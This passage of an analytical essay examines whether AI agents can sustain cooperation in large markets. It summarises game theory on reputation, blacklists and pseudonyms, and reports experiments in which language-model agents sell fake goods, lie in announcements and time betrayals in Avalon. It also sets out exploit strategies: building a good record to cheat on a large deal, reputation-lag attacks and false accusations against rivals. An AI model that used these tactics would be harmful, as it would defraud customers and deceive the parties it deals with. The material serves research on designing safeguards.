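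But Kandori pointed out that contagion punishes innocent players for one agent's defection, and that a little noise makes cooperation collapse. Ellison found a version that survives random mistakes, but said it would fail if a single player were "crazy" and always defected. One overt defector among 10,000 agents ends cooperation after about 17 rounds.

Agents that know defection can spread this way may not cooperate even at the start. Heller and Mohlin (2018) explain in *Observations on Cooperation* that each agent in a large group would think it likely that defection had already begun to spread somewhere, even after a long run of cooperative partners. The agent would then expect to have little cooperation left to protect.

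### Why patience doesn't save anonymous cooperation

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that no strategy, even a less drastic one, can tolerate some defections and still deter cheating in a large anonymous group if the number of overt defectors is hard to predict. The result holds however patient the agents are. It holds even if everybody can observe every action, as long as agents don't know whom they are facing when they choose.

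The imitation behind this result is unusual because the cheater poses as an overt defector, not as a trustworthy agent. A rational agent, meaning one that maximises its own long-run payoff, can cheat in every round and be mistaken for one of the overt defectors that everybody expected anyway. The others can't tell it apart from them, so they can deter it only by cooperating less with everyone. Cheating would be unprofitable only if the whole group cooperated noticeably less whenever it contained one more defector.

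An earlier draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, gives a bound for the prisoner's dilemma. With the standard payoffs, G = 1 and L = 0.5, the argument goes as follows:

1. If a rational agent defects in every round, a group with n other defectors behaves exactly like a group with n + 1.
2. Within any group, an overt defector earns at least 4/3 as much as a rational agent, because both meet the same mix of partners. If rational agents cooperate with probability α, the defector averages 2α against them. Two rational agents can average at most 1.5α against each other, and only if they never cooperate at the same time.
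3. Let A be a rational agent's average payoff, and B what that average would be with one more defector in the group. Always defecting earns at least (4/3)B, so a rational agent sticks to its strategy only if A ≥ (4/3)B.
4. When the number of defectors is uncertain, adding one to it hardly changes the probabilities. Let Δ be the largest change in the probability of any set of possible numbers. Average payoffs can't exceed 1, so A − B is at most Δ.
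5. By step 3, A − B is at least B/3, so B is at most 3Δ. A is therefore at most 4Δ.

If overt defectors are rare and independent of one another, and there are n of them on average, Δ is about 1/√(2πn), so the average payoff is at most about 4/√(2πn). For other payoffs, the 4 becomes (1 + G)/min{G, L}.

| Expected number of overt defectors | Upper limit on a rational agent's average payoff |
|---|---|
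| 3 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |

This formula doesn't include the size of the group or δ, so an average of 100 defectors has the same effect among a million agents (0.01% of the group) as among 10,000. With fewer than about three expected defectors, the limit is above 1, so it rules nothing out.

The damage comes more from uncertainty about the number of defectors than from the number itself. If everybody knew that exactly 100 of the 10,000 agents were overt defectors, but not which ones, one more defector would eventually show up as the 101st, and the group could react. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect, but have not proved, that sufficiently patient agents could then earn about 1 − (100/9,999) × 1.5, or 0.985.

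Copies of one model could all turn out to be defectors together, so that a market contains either no defectors or 3,000. A single rational cheat would then stand out. But such a market would probably also contain some agents that misbehave for other reasons, such as a careless owner's instructions. If there were 100 of these on average, acting independently, one more defector would again be about as hard to notice as before.

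Uneven matching does not help much either. With the standard payoffs, the theorem still applies if some pairs are up to about 1.4 times as likely to meet as others.

### Keeping the group small

Agents may do better in a small group if a large one is almost sure to contain defectors, but a small group offers fewer deals. In a draft paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky work out the group size that best balances these effects for very patient, anonymous agents. They assume that each agent is an overt defector with probability ε and that the number of useful deals grows in proportion to the size of the group.

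Under contagion, cooperation lasts only if the group contains no defectors, which has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. The group's value to a member is therefore proportional to N(1 − ε)ᴺ, which is highest when N is about 1/ε. With ε = 1%, N(1 − ε)ᴺ is about 9 for a group of 10, 37 for a group of 100 and 3 for a group of 500. Even at the best size, there is a 63% chance that a defector is present and cooperation collapses.

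With the standard payoffs, better strategies might allow a group about four times as large. This estimate comes from an upper limit for strategies that remain worth following however many defectors there are. Sugaya and Wolitzky only conjecture that some strategy can reach the limit, but the best group size is still proportional to 1/ε.

In this model, agents are already as patient as they could be, and a larger circle of trust becomes worthwhile only if the share of defectors falls. For an anonymous market to grow tenfold, developers would have to cut the share of defectors to a tenth. The usual explanation for small circles of trust is instead that people meet outsiders too rarely to retaliate, which implies that more patience or more frequent dealings should widen the circle.

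### Knowing who the partner is

If every agent has a fixed identity that its partners recognise before they act, each pair can run its own grim trigger. An overt defector then loses the cooperation of each victim without affecting dealings between other agents.

Any two agents in a large group rarely meet. An agent meets a particular partner once in N − 1 rounds on average, so with δ = 0.99 it expects 99/(N − 1) further meetings. For cooperation to last, those meetings must be worth at least the 1 gained by cheating today. Leaving aside doubts about the partner, this condition can hold in groups of up to 100 agents. With 10,000 agents, the expected number of further meetings is about 0.01, and δ would have to be at least 0.9999.

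Agents might do better by reacting to how their partners have treated others. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) studies this strategy when agents can't talk and each is an overt defector with a fixed probability. Cooperation is possible when (1 − δ)N is small, where δ is the discount factor and N is the number of agents, because retaliation within pairs is enough to sustain it. As (1 − δ)N grows without limit, average payoffs fall to zero, even if everybody knows who has met whom.

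This is because information travels too slowly. In each round, an agent learns only whether one partner cooperated or defected, which is one bit. That partner's action can also reflect what it has learned about others, but it is still one bit. Keeping track of N individual agents takes a number of bits, and therefore rounds, proportional to N. In a group of 10,000, a cheat can expect to be gone before the others identify it.

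With 10,000 agents and δ = 0.99, (1 − δ)N is 100, but the theorem is a result about limits and doesn't establish how large this number must be. If 1% of agents are defectors, a rough calculation using the proof's inequality shows that the theorem starts to restrict cooperation only in groups of about 250,000. Retaliation within pairs fails in much smaller groups. For sizes in between, the theorem leaves open whether a cleverer strategy could work.

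Knowing agents' identities also helps a group only if it can make an identified defector worse off than its other members. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) showed in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* that cooperation in large groups survives overt defectors only if the group can hold a defector's payoff below the average. A group can do this in a prisoner's dilemma with known partners, because agents can defect against the defector and still cooperate with one another. It is harder when everyone receives the benefits of cooperation. In large groups, voluntary contributions to a shared good fail even if members can send money to contributors, but compulsory fines for non-contributors can sustain contributions.

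### Passing on the names of defectors

Agents that can talk before each deal can spread the names of suspected cheaters much faster. In the simplest scheme that Sugaya and Wolitzky studied, each agent keeps a blacklist of those it believes have cheated an honest partner. Partners exchange blacklists when they meet, and each agent defects against those on its list and cooperates with everyone else.

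The cheat's name spreads through the same meetings as contagion does, so the number of agents that know it roughly doubles each round, even though the cheat won't pass it on. In a group of 10,000, practically every agent knows the name after about 17 rounds. The cheat again earns a weighted total of about 24 instead of nearly 100, but this time the honest agents keep cooperating with one another.

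Cooperation is therefore possible when (1 − δ)log N is small. With 10,000 agents and δ = 0.99, this is 0.09, compared with 100 for (1 − δ)N. The condition can't be relaxed much, because the number of agents who have heard of a defection can at most double each round, reaching no more than 2ᵗ after t rounds. This too is a limit result, but the doubling shows why it should hold reasonably well with 10,000 agents.

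In the 2020 version of *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that talking helps in such large groups only if a message can contain a separate verdict on each of a substantial share of the agents. A general warning about cheats is not enough. People would find such long lists hard to exchange, but software can do it easily, since one bit on each of 10,000 agents takes up 1,250 bytes. Agents can also talk more often than they trade, a case the 2021 paper covers in an extension. If they exchange lists ten times between deals, a name could reach almost everybody within two rounds of trading.

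Blacklists have two weaknesses even when everybody tells the truth. The first is that an agent that defects against a blacklisted partner could end up on a blacklist itself. To prevent this, Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest in a draft that an agent be listed only if it defects while its partner cooperates. The second arises if an agent learns that most of the group are defectors. It then has few honest partners left to lose, so it may as well cheat them too. This is unlikely, but fear of it can spread, since an agent may worry that its partner has learned this or suspects that others have. Simple blacklists are therefore only approximately stable. Sugaya and Wolitzky also constructed an exactly stable but much more complicated strategy, in which agents cooperate only after their messages have established that enough of the group is rational.

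### Agents that lie about one another

These results depend on how defectors choose their messages. In the 2020 bad-apples draft, which already contained the blacklists, overt defectors have to defect but choose their messages to maximise their own payoff, as rational agents do. According to the draft, the results would be harder to prove if defectors chose messages "adversarially". In the 2021 paper, a strategy must make it worthwhile for rational agents to follow it in both their messages and their actions, and the paper's complicated strategy does this.

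Suppose that agents merge every blacklist they receive with their own, and that a saboteur adds a competitor's honest agents to its list. The false names spread as fast as true ones, and after about 17 rounds almost every agent defects against the competitor. If the saboteur instead names agents at random, a few more each round, it can end cooperation altogether, as one permanent defector does under contagion.

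Rival developers have a motive to tell the first kind of lie. It would work well on models that let a bad label outweigh good conduct, as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 did in de Melo and colleagues' games.

Before acting on an accusation, agents could demand evidence, such as a signed record of the deal, or wait until several partners have accused the same agent. A signature can prove that the deal took place and what the parties sent each other, but somebody still has to judge whether the translation was junk. Waiting for three accusers roughly triples the number of victims a cheat can have before anyone else reacts, and a liar that runs many agents can make all three accusations itself.

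The theory also assumes that reporting takes no effort. If an agent must work to check a delivery and document a fault, most of the benefit of that work goes to others. Reporting then resembles the shared good in Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2023 paper, and agents in a large market may report too little unless they lose something by staying silent.

### Seeing a few of the partner's past actions

A buyer that can see the seller's record doesn't need to rely on gossip. The best-known model that uses such records is image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced in 1998. Each agent has an image that improves when it helps somebody, and agents help only partners with good images.

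Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, explain why this is fragile. An agent's future depends on its own image, not its partner's. Refusing to help a cheat harms its image as much as refusing to help an honest partner, so it has no reason to treat the two differently unless it is exactly indifferent between helping and refusing. Other models, based on "standing", don't mark agents down for refusing a partner in bad standing. But to judge whether a past refusal was justified, an observer has to know the refused partner's standing, which depends on how that partner treated its own partners, and so on without end.

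Heller and Mohlin asked what simple records can do when the population includes a few committed agents, which follow fixed rules whether or not the rules benefit them. Before each meeting, an agent sees k actions drawn at random from its partner's whole history, but not what the other side did in those meetings. All agents are very patient, and the population is so large that no two agents expect to meet again.

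The outcome depends on whether G is larger than L. Defecting gains an agent G against a cooperator and saves it L against a defector, and a record helps it guess which kind of partner it faces. Suppose, for example, that partners with clean records cooperate 95% of the time and partners with bad records 20% of the time. The immediate gains from defecting are then:

| Payoffs | Against a clean record | Against a bad record |
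|---|---|---|
| G = 1, L = 0.5 (standard) | 0.975 | 0.60 |
| G = 0.5, L = 1 | 0.525 | 0.90 |

The agent has to weigh these gains against what it would lose in later deals by adding one more defection to its record. That loss is the same whoever the partner is. If it is 0.7, an agent with the payoffs in the second row cooperates with clean partners and defects against bad ones, which is how a record is supposed to work. An agent with the standard payoffs does the reverse, defecting against clean partners because the gain is large and cooperating with bad ones to protect its record. With the standard payoffs, no other size of loss would make it defect against only the bad ones either.

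Heller and Mohlin proved that if G is greater than L, universal defection is the only outcome that survives a few committed agents, however many past actions each agent sees. The proof assumes that agents react only to their partner's record and that the committed agents don't all behave like everyone else. If agents can also react to their own history or to the date, it follows only that full cooperation can't last. If agents can exchange messages before they play, cooperation is still unstable, and the population switches from time to time between cooperation and defection, much as it does with Robson's secret handshake.

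The standard payoffs, G = 1 and L = 0.5, do not meet this condition. Clark and colleagues point out that Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton's 1981 article on the evolution of cooperation also used these values. Many of the experiments with language models adopted them, so in their games a record of past actions alone could not support full cooperation among agents that calculate correctly.

In real deals, G and L may be about equal, because a seller saves the same effort by delivering junk whether or not the buyer pays. Heller and Mohlin found that cooperation is possible when G and L are exactly equal, but that it isn't stable against small groups of agents that try a different strategy.

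### Records when being exploited is costly

If L is greater than G and agents see at least two past actions, full cooperation can last. Heller and Mohlin showed that there is essentially only one way to achieve it. Agents cooperate if they see no defections by their partner and defect if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, some cooperate and others defect.

This mixture is necessary. If no agent reacted to a single defection, an agent could cheat occasionally, and its partners would almost never see two defections at once. If every agent reacted, each punishment would add a defection to the punisher's own record and provoke further punishments, so defection would spread as it does under contagion.

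With G = 1, L = 3, two visible actions and committed agents that act at random, their formula implies that one normal agent in six defects after seeing a single defection. In this example, two thirds of the agents that show a single defection are normal agents that were punishing another agent. Leniency therefore makes sense, but cheating still lowers an agent's payoff. An agent that defects in a random tenth of its meetings shows a clean sample 81% of the time, but its partners still defect against it in 4% of meetings. Its average payoff is 0.95, compared with 1 for staying honest.

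Cooperation is easier when being exploited is worse, because a high L gives agents a selfish reason to defect against suspected cheats. Without such a reason, nobody punishes them. So if a marketplace insures victims and this lowers L from 3 to 0.5 while G stays at 1, buyers lose less to cheats but also have less reason to avoid a seller with a bad record.

Clark and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different record, a running count of an agent's defections. Mistakes sometimes add to the count too. Agents have limited lifetimes, and newcomers start at zero. Two partners cooperate if both counts are below a threshold K, and otherwise both defect.

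If K is too low, mistakes push most honest agents over the threshold before the end of their lives, but if it is too high, an agent with a fresh record can cheat many times before anybody reacts. An agent just below the threshold is supposed to defect when it meets a partner above it, but defecting will ruin its own record, so it does so only if L is large enough.

The strategy can be stable only if G is less than L/(1 + L). With the standard L of 0.5, G would have to be below one third, and with G = 1 no value of L is high enough. When lifetimes are long and mistakes are rare, L/(1 + L) is also the largest share of cooperators the strategy can support, which is 71% when G = 0.5 and L = 2.5. If G is between L/(1 + L) and L, other strategies may still work. If G is L or more, Clark and colleagues found that records of an agent's own actions can't support cooperation that is stable in their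 sense, where each agent strictly prefers to follow the strategy.

### Seeing how past partners behaved

These records don't show whether an agent cheated an honest partner or defended itself against a cheat. Heller and Mohlin found that showing what both parties did in past deals helps in some games and does harm in others.

They first considered a record that shows only whether a past deal went well or ended in conflict, not who was at fault. A cheat gains G, then loses 1 + L each time a later partner defects against it in response. With the standard payoffs, one defection therefore has to provoke at least 1/1.5, or 0.67, retaliations on average to make cheating unprofitable. But the conflict also appears on the victim's record, where it provokes just as many. Each conflict then leads to about 1.33 new ones, and their number grows until nearly everybody defects. To prevent this growth,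 G has to be less than (1 + L)/2, which is 0.75 with the standard L.

The limit on G is the same if the record shows exactly what each side did. Above that limit, deterring cheats takes so much retaliation that an agent seen defecting on a cooperator is more likely to be a normal agent that was punishing somebody than a committed defector. Partners then have more to fear from an agent that defected on another defector. They punish that agent instead, and the punishment for defecting on a cooperator becomes too weak to deter it.

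When G = 0.6 and L = 0.5, cooperation is possible if agents see both sides' actions but not if they see only their partner's. When G = 2.5 and L = 3, the simpler record can support cooperation, but adding the other side's actions prevents it. In the standard game, where G = 1, neither record supports cooperation.

Showing agents less of a partner's history solves the problem. Heller and Mohlin proved that if agents see only what a partner did when the other side cooperated, cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff, including the standard one. Agents can then punish a cheat by defecting, without harming their own records. A marketplace could do this by publishing only how a seller treated customers who paid honestly.

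The marketplace would first have to find out which customers paid honestly. If it relied on the seller's word, a cheating seller could accuse each victim of cheating too, and the deal would disappear from the seller's record. Heller and Mohlin's model leaves out this attack because its agents can't manipulate what others observe.

The next table compares these forms of observation in large groups with a few permanent defectors. In each case, as in repeated matches, everyone defecting is also an equilibrium.

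| What an agent can observe | When cooperation can last | With G = 1, L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only how its own anonymous partners act | Only if the number of defectors is small or predictable | No, if many defectors are expected and their number is uncertain |
| Also who each partner is | (1 − δ)N is small | Yes, if the same pairs meet often |
| Also messages that name defectors | (1 − δ)log N is small | Yes, if agents can trust the messages |
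| A few of the partner's past actions | G < L | No |
| A count of the partner's defections, with a fixed threshold | G < L/(1 + L) | No |
| Both sides of the partner's past deals, or whether they ended in conflict | G < (1 + L)/2 | No |
| Only the partner's past actions towards cooperators | Any G and L with G < 1 + L | Yes, if the record is accurate |

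## Agents that earn a good record and then exploit it

Even an accurate record shows only how an agent behaved in past deals. Suppose the translation agency's agent has translated 200 manuals well, each for a different customer. A new customer sees this record and orders a translation of its whole product library, a job worth 20 times as much as a manual. If the agent is a mimic, it may have behaved well to get an order like this.

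In a long match between two partners, the victim would at least have gained from the mimic's earlier cooperation. Here, 200 other customers got the good translations, and the new customer gets only bad ones.

### When a theft is worth more than the record

Let a deal of size s multiply every payoff by s, so honest work earns s and cheating earns (1 + G)s. The average deal has size m, and δ now covers further deals with any customer. Suppose that every later partner sees a defection and refuses to deal with the agent again. If the agent stays honest, it earns s now and an average of δ/(1 − δ) × m later. If it cheats, it earns (1 + G)s now and nothing later. Cheating pays when

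sG > δ/(1 − δ) × m.

With G = 1, an agent gains by cheating on any deal more than nine times the average size if its δ is 0.9, or more than three times the average if its δ is 0.75. It would need a δ of about 0.95 or more to be trusted with the library order.

A mimic can wait for a deal this large. Suppose that one deal in 100 has size 20, all the others have size 1, and δ is 0.9. An honest agent earns 11.9 on average over its lifetime. A mimic that works honestly on small deals and cheats on the first large one earns about 12.8. Of these mimics, 91% stop trading before a large deal arrives, so they finish with perfect records.

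G can be much larger than 1 when an agent handles other people's money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee on the value customers entrust to it and can steal some share of that value. If the fee is 10% and the agent can take everything, it gets ten times as much by stealing as by working honestly, so G is 9 (ignoring the effort of honest work). At δ = 0.9, the agent then gains by stealing from any deal larger than average.

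In the model, a better and longer record attracts more business, which makes the record more valuable but also gives the agent more to steal. If a good record doubles the size of every deal, the deal size at which cheating becomes worthwhile also doubles, so it stays at the same multiple of the average. The danger comes from a record that attracts an occasional deal far larger than the rest.

The formula also assumes the harshest possible punishment. If only a third of defections are detected, the tipping point at δ = 0.9 falls from nine times the average to three. A forgiving score lowers the tipping point further. In one version of the model by Gatta and colleagues, the score is a moving average, so a single theft lowers it only a little. If each new rating has a weight of 10% and business is proportional to the score, an agent with a perfect score that cheats once and then returns to honest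 work drops to 90% of its usual business and gradually recovers. With δ = 0.9, the business it loses adds up to less than half an average deal, so it can profitably cheat on a deal of ordinary size.

### Limits on deal size and ratings weighted by value

A marketplace could forbid deals above the tipping point, but the operator would have to know each agent's δ, and no limit would deter an agent whose owner is secretly about to retire it. A low limit would also prevent honest agents from taking their largest orders. The customer with the product library might do better to order one manual at a time and check each before ordering the next. The agent would then gain 1 by cheating on the first manual but lose the orders for the other 19.

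A limit on the size of each deal does little if the agent can accept many deals at once. Ten ordinary orders on the same day add up to one order ten times as large. Software can accept them all, whereas a human translation agency would run out of translators.

Slow ratings have the same effect. With one average deal per round, G = 1 and δ = 0.9, an agent gains by cheating everyone if it can finish seven deals before the first bad rating appears. *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies* (Sirur and Muller, 2022) found that attacks using this delay are effective for an agent that is about to leave. A useful limit would therefore apply to the total value of all deals whose results buyers don't yet know.

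Many rating systems also give large and small deals equal weight. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) gives the example of a seller that is honest in five deals worth 700 each and then cheats in one worth 2,000. The seller was honest in 83% of its deals, but those deals made up only 64% of the total value. The paper proposes a system that lowers a seller's reputation more for cheating on larger deals. But weighting by value means that cheating on small deals does little harm to a seller's score. A seller that is honest in one deal worth 2,000 and cheats in five worth 100 each still scores 80%.

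Weighting also changes the record only after the large theft. *ReputationPro* (2013) criticises using a single score for every kind of deal, since it reflects a seller's general standing and can hardly predict how the next deal will go. A buyer could instead look at the seller's record in deals of similar size and type. The agent with 200 good manuals would then count as a newcomer to large orders. That protects the buyer, but honest agents would have to find somebody willing to give them their first large order.

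*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested five published systems against sellers that were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones. The simulated market had 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers that cheated at random half the time, and 250 that cheated only on large sales. A seller kept a quarter of the price as profit on an honest sale and the full price when it cheated by shipping nothing, so G was 3. The table shows the profit of each kind of cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's.

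| System | Cheating at random | Cheating only on large sales |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 146 |
| Beta Reputation System | 63 | 126 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 225 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 200 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 35 |

Three of the systems made random cheating unprofitable but still let sellers profit by choosing when to cheat. TRAVOS did well against random cheats but worst against selective ones. Kerr and Cohen say this is partly because its buyers rely on their own experience once they have enough of it, so a buyer that has had several good small deals with a seller ignores other buyers' warnings.

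Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own design, limits the size of a sale according to the seller's record. A seller needs trust units in proportion to the value of the sale, and the market operator holds them until the buyer reports. The seller earns more units if the sale was honest and forfeits the held units if it cheated, and it can't use the same units to secure two sales at once. However, a seller with steady business gradually collects more units than it needs and can cheat with the surplus. In these simulations, buyers always reported honestly and the attackers used untuned settings, so the system could perform worse in a real market.

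Gatta and colleagues consider a financial stake instead, which the agent forfeits if it cheats. On a deal ten times the average size, the agent with a 10% fee and δ = 0.9 would need to stake 90% of the deal's value to make stealing unprofitable if it had no record to lose, and 81% if it had one. Even a valuable record therefore replaces only a small part of the stake on large deals. Stakes also tie up an honest agent's money, which makes honest work less profitable.

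### Language-model sellers in a simulated market

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models behave in a market with ratings. GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds, with five runs per condition. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller that passed off a low-quality product as high-quality made $6 instead of the $4 it would have made on a real one, and the buyer lost $4 instead of gaining $4. Each seller could spend $18 per round on production, so it could make $16 by selling four high-quality products or $54 by selling nine fakes.

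The prompt told sellers to maximise their total profit and mentioned that they could advertise any quality, whatever they made, but it did not tell them to deceive. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and rated each purchase with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The totals became public after a delay.

In every round, Lei and colleagues asked each seller about five weaknesses of rating systems, taken from Kerr and Cohen. For each weakness, the seller chose between an exploitative answer and an honest one. These interviews took place outside the game, and the answers did not enter the sellers' memory.

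| Weakness | What the seller was considering | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed ratings | Acting dishonestly before bad ratings become visible | 16.2% |
| Unequal deal values | Cutting prices to build a reputation quickly, perhaps to use it later | 23.2% |
| Opening window | Selling low quality while buyers know nothing about the seller | 43.4% |
| New identity | Clearing many bad reviews by restarting | 63.4% |
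| Exit | Selling low quality in an imagined final round | 100% |

Interviews like these can show whether a model recognises an opportunity and will endorse taking it. They can't show that the model would have thought of the exploit itself, because the question describes it and offers it as an option. They also can't show that the model would act on its answer.

The wording of the questions makes the rates hard to compare. The question about unequal deal values asked about cutting prices to win customers, which sellers in this market couldn't do and which isn't dishonest in itself. The restart question stated that sellers had already committed fraud. The exit question asked whether they would sell low-quality goods, which is honest if they advertise the goods as low quality, although the alternative answer was to "remain Honest".

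The sellers' actions are better evidence. In the runs with interviews, about 26% of the products they listed were fakes. In another set of runs, with only ratings, fakes made up about 13% of sales. When sellers reasoned in writing about fakes, they also turned to deception more often in rounds 8 to 10, as one would expect when they know the end is near.

However, buyers had so much money that every product sold, even if its seller had terrible ratings. A good record was therefore worth nothing, and the tipping point was zero. Lei and colleagues point out that a seller that cared only about profit would have sold only fakes from the first round. GPT-4o was far more honest than that. Its honesty may not carry over to newer models, which defected almost every time in the one-shot dilemmas of *CoopEval*.

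They tested a safeguard called a warrant, which a seller could attach to a product to guarantee its advertised quality. For a high-quality claim, the seller staked $8. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and received the stake if the claim was false. If challenged, a seller that faked a warranted product lost $2 instead of making $6, so honestly selling high quality was the better choice if buyers challenged more than a quarter of fakes. The penalty applied in the same round as the sale, so it worked equally well in the last round.

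| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine high-quality products sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Warrants were voluntary and fakes without them still sold, so a seller that cared only about profit could have ignored them. The improvement must come at least partly from how GPT-4o responded to the offer of a warrant. Lei and colleagues also posted messages about rising fees, a price war or an urgent debt in the sellers' chat. With warrants, sellers sold no fakes under the fee message and an average of one under the debt message. Under the price-war message they sold eight, only slightly fewer than the 9.8 they sold with ratings alone. Oddly, ratings-only markets had far fewer fakes with any of these messages than without one, which is another reason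 to be careful with results from five runs.

### Hidden opponents in Avalon

In the market, sellers could cheat from the start without losing customers. Agents have more reason to wait in The Resistance: Avalon, a board game with hidden roles. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) reports on 188 games between agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are hidden opponents who know each other's roles. Players discuss whom to send on each mission and vote on the team. An opponent on the team can secretly make the mission fail. The good side needs three successful missions out of five, but even then the opponents win if they identify Merlin, a good player who knows who they are.

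The opponents can let two missions succeed and still win by sabotaging the other three. An opponent that sabotages the first mission, which has a team of two, immediately comes under suspicion. One that lets it succeed looks trustworthy and is more likely to be picked for later teams.

In most of the games, agents kept memories from one game to the next. After each game they learned everybody's role and wrote short comments on the other players, which they could read in later games. In 50 games between the same five agents, Ellawela found 105 remarks in the discussions that referred to past games. The agents also described one another differently depending on their roles. They called one player, Bob, "straightforward" 27 times when he had been good and never when he had been an opponent. They already knew his role when they wrote this, so it doesn't show that they could have worked out his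 role during play.

Ellawela ranked the players by how many favourable words were written about them in the first 20 games. Over the next 30 games, the top two received 46% more places on teams than the bottom two, or 38% more excluding the times players chose themselves. But the game assigned roles at random each time, so a player with an excellent reputation was as likely as anyone else to be an opponent in the next game, and would then have more chances to sabotage. Some agents noticed this, including Bob, who warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

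Opponents more often waited, letting early missions succeed, when the model reasoned for longer. They did so in 27 of 76 five-player games (36%) at the lowest reasoning setting and in 9 of 12 (75%) at the medium and high settings. It is plausible that longer reasoning makes waiting more common, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a smaller experiment that varied only the reasoning setting, opponents waited in none of six games at the low setting, five of six at medium and four of six at high, so reasoning beyond the medium level did not make waiting more common.

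All the agents came from one model family. The game assigns deception as a role, and the prompt also told opponents to "deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy". The experiment therefore tests how well a model times a betrayal it was instructed to commit, but not whether an agent with an ordinary job would plan one.

### Announcements that others can check

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had agents play a game where lying was optional, and in some runs gave them a record of their neighbours' honesty. Twenty copies of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini built up industry and weapons for up to 40 turns, and all of them lost if they exhausted a shared natural resource. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore this resource. An agent could attack a neighbour that had fewer weapons and take some of its industry. Before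 each turn, agents announced whether they would attack and whom. The honesty record showed how often each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions.

Comparing announcements with actions avoids the main problem of interviews because it measures what agents did. When the prompt didn't mention lying, 44% of announcements were false, compared with 65% when it permitted lying. Some of the false announcements may have been changes of plan, since an agent could have had good reasons to call off an attack by the time its turn came.

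In most false announcements, the agent either made a threat it did not carry out or attacked a different neighbour from the one it had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked, the closest equivalent to a mimic's betrayal, in only about 0.4% to 2% of announcements. But patient mimics would also produce a low rate, and 1% of the 800 announcements in a full game would still be eight betrayals.

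Records of honesty left the overall rate of lying about the same, but agents broke promises of peace less often. No runs ended in extinction, compared with 13% without the records. When agents had no permission to lie, the share of the natural resource left at the end rose from 40% to 54%, and the share of agents that survived rose from 26% to 32%. Attacks stayed about as common. The agents apparently became better at coping with one another's lies.

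### Who had instructions to deceive, and whom memory helped

| Study | What the prompt told agents about deception | What agents could learn about others' past | What changed with this information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | That false advertising was possible | Public ratings | Not tested, since every market had ratings |
| Ellawela | Opponents had to deceive | Roles and conduct in earlier games | Opponents won 40 of 60 games, compared with 48 of 60 without memory |
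| Bhandary and colleagues | Nothing, or that lying was allowed | Whether announcements had come true | Fewer broken promises of peace and no extinctions |

Language models misled others in both the market and the sustainability game without being instructed to. In the sustainability game, agents lied more when they had permission, but mostly to misdirect others and rarely to betray a promise of peace.

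Memory seems to have helped honest agents more than mimics in both studies that compared agents with and without it. The Avalon result comes from matched sets of games with five to ten players, and a difference of eight wins in 60 could easily be chance. Players with good reputations also got more places on teams, which shows how a mimic could benefit from memory. Agents in Avalon could not plan for this because they didn't know which role they would have in the next game. The owner of a trading agent knows what role it will play later, and can have it build a good record for as long as necessary.

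None of the three experiments tested the tipping point. In the market, deals came at only two prices and sellers lost no business over poor ratings. Avalon reshuffled its roles after every game, and the records in the sustainability game covered announcements but not attacks. A proper test would have too few customers for all the sellers, occasionally offer a trusted seller an order 10 or 20 times the usual size, and compare models from several developers.

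## New names, shared models and the developer's reputation

A record deters cheating only if it stays attached to the agent that earned it. Suppose the translation agency's agent delivers junk, gets a bad review and returns the next day under a new name. The review is accurate and public, but the next customer can't connect it to the agent.

### What free names cost newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled a large market where agents can change their names for free. Agents meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma with G = L = 1, and everyone can see what each name has done. In every round, a fixed share of agents leaves for good and new ones replace them. An agent that has just changed its name looks exactly like a new agent.

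If names were permanent, agents could achieve almost full cooperation with a mild rule. They would cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and defect against the rest. If agents can change names freely, one can cheat and rename itself, and others will cooperate with it as a newcomer in the next round.

Newcomers therefore have to do worse than established agents. Say that each newcomer forgoes d in its first round. An established seller that cheats and renames itself gains G now and loses d in the next round, if there is one. This is unprofitable when δd ≥ G, or

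d ≥ G/δ.

With G = 1 and δ = 0.9, d has to be about 1.1, slightly more than an agent earns from a round of mutual cooperation.

In Friedman and Resnick's version, which they call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established agents, who sometimes defect against them without harming their own records. If a tenth of the agents leave each round, established agents have to defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. Part of what newcomers lose goes to the established agents, so the total loss is only about half a round of cooperation per agent, or 5% of all possible payoffs in this market. The loss rises to 14% if a quarter of the agents leave each round.

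Even honest newcomers pay these dues. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large market where agents sometimes make mistakes. One alternative is to trust newcomers until somebody cheats, but in a large market a mistake would end that trust in nearly every round. Starting newcomers on small orders is also less efficient, because both sides miss out on the gains from a full-sized deal.

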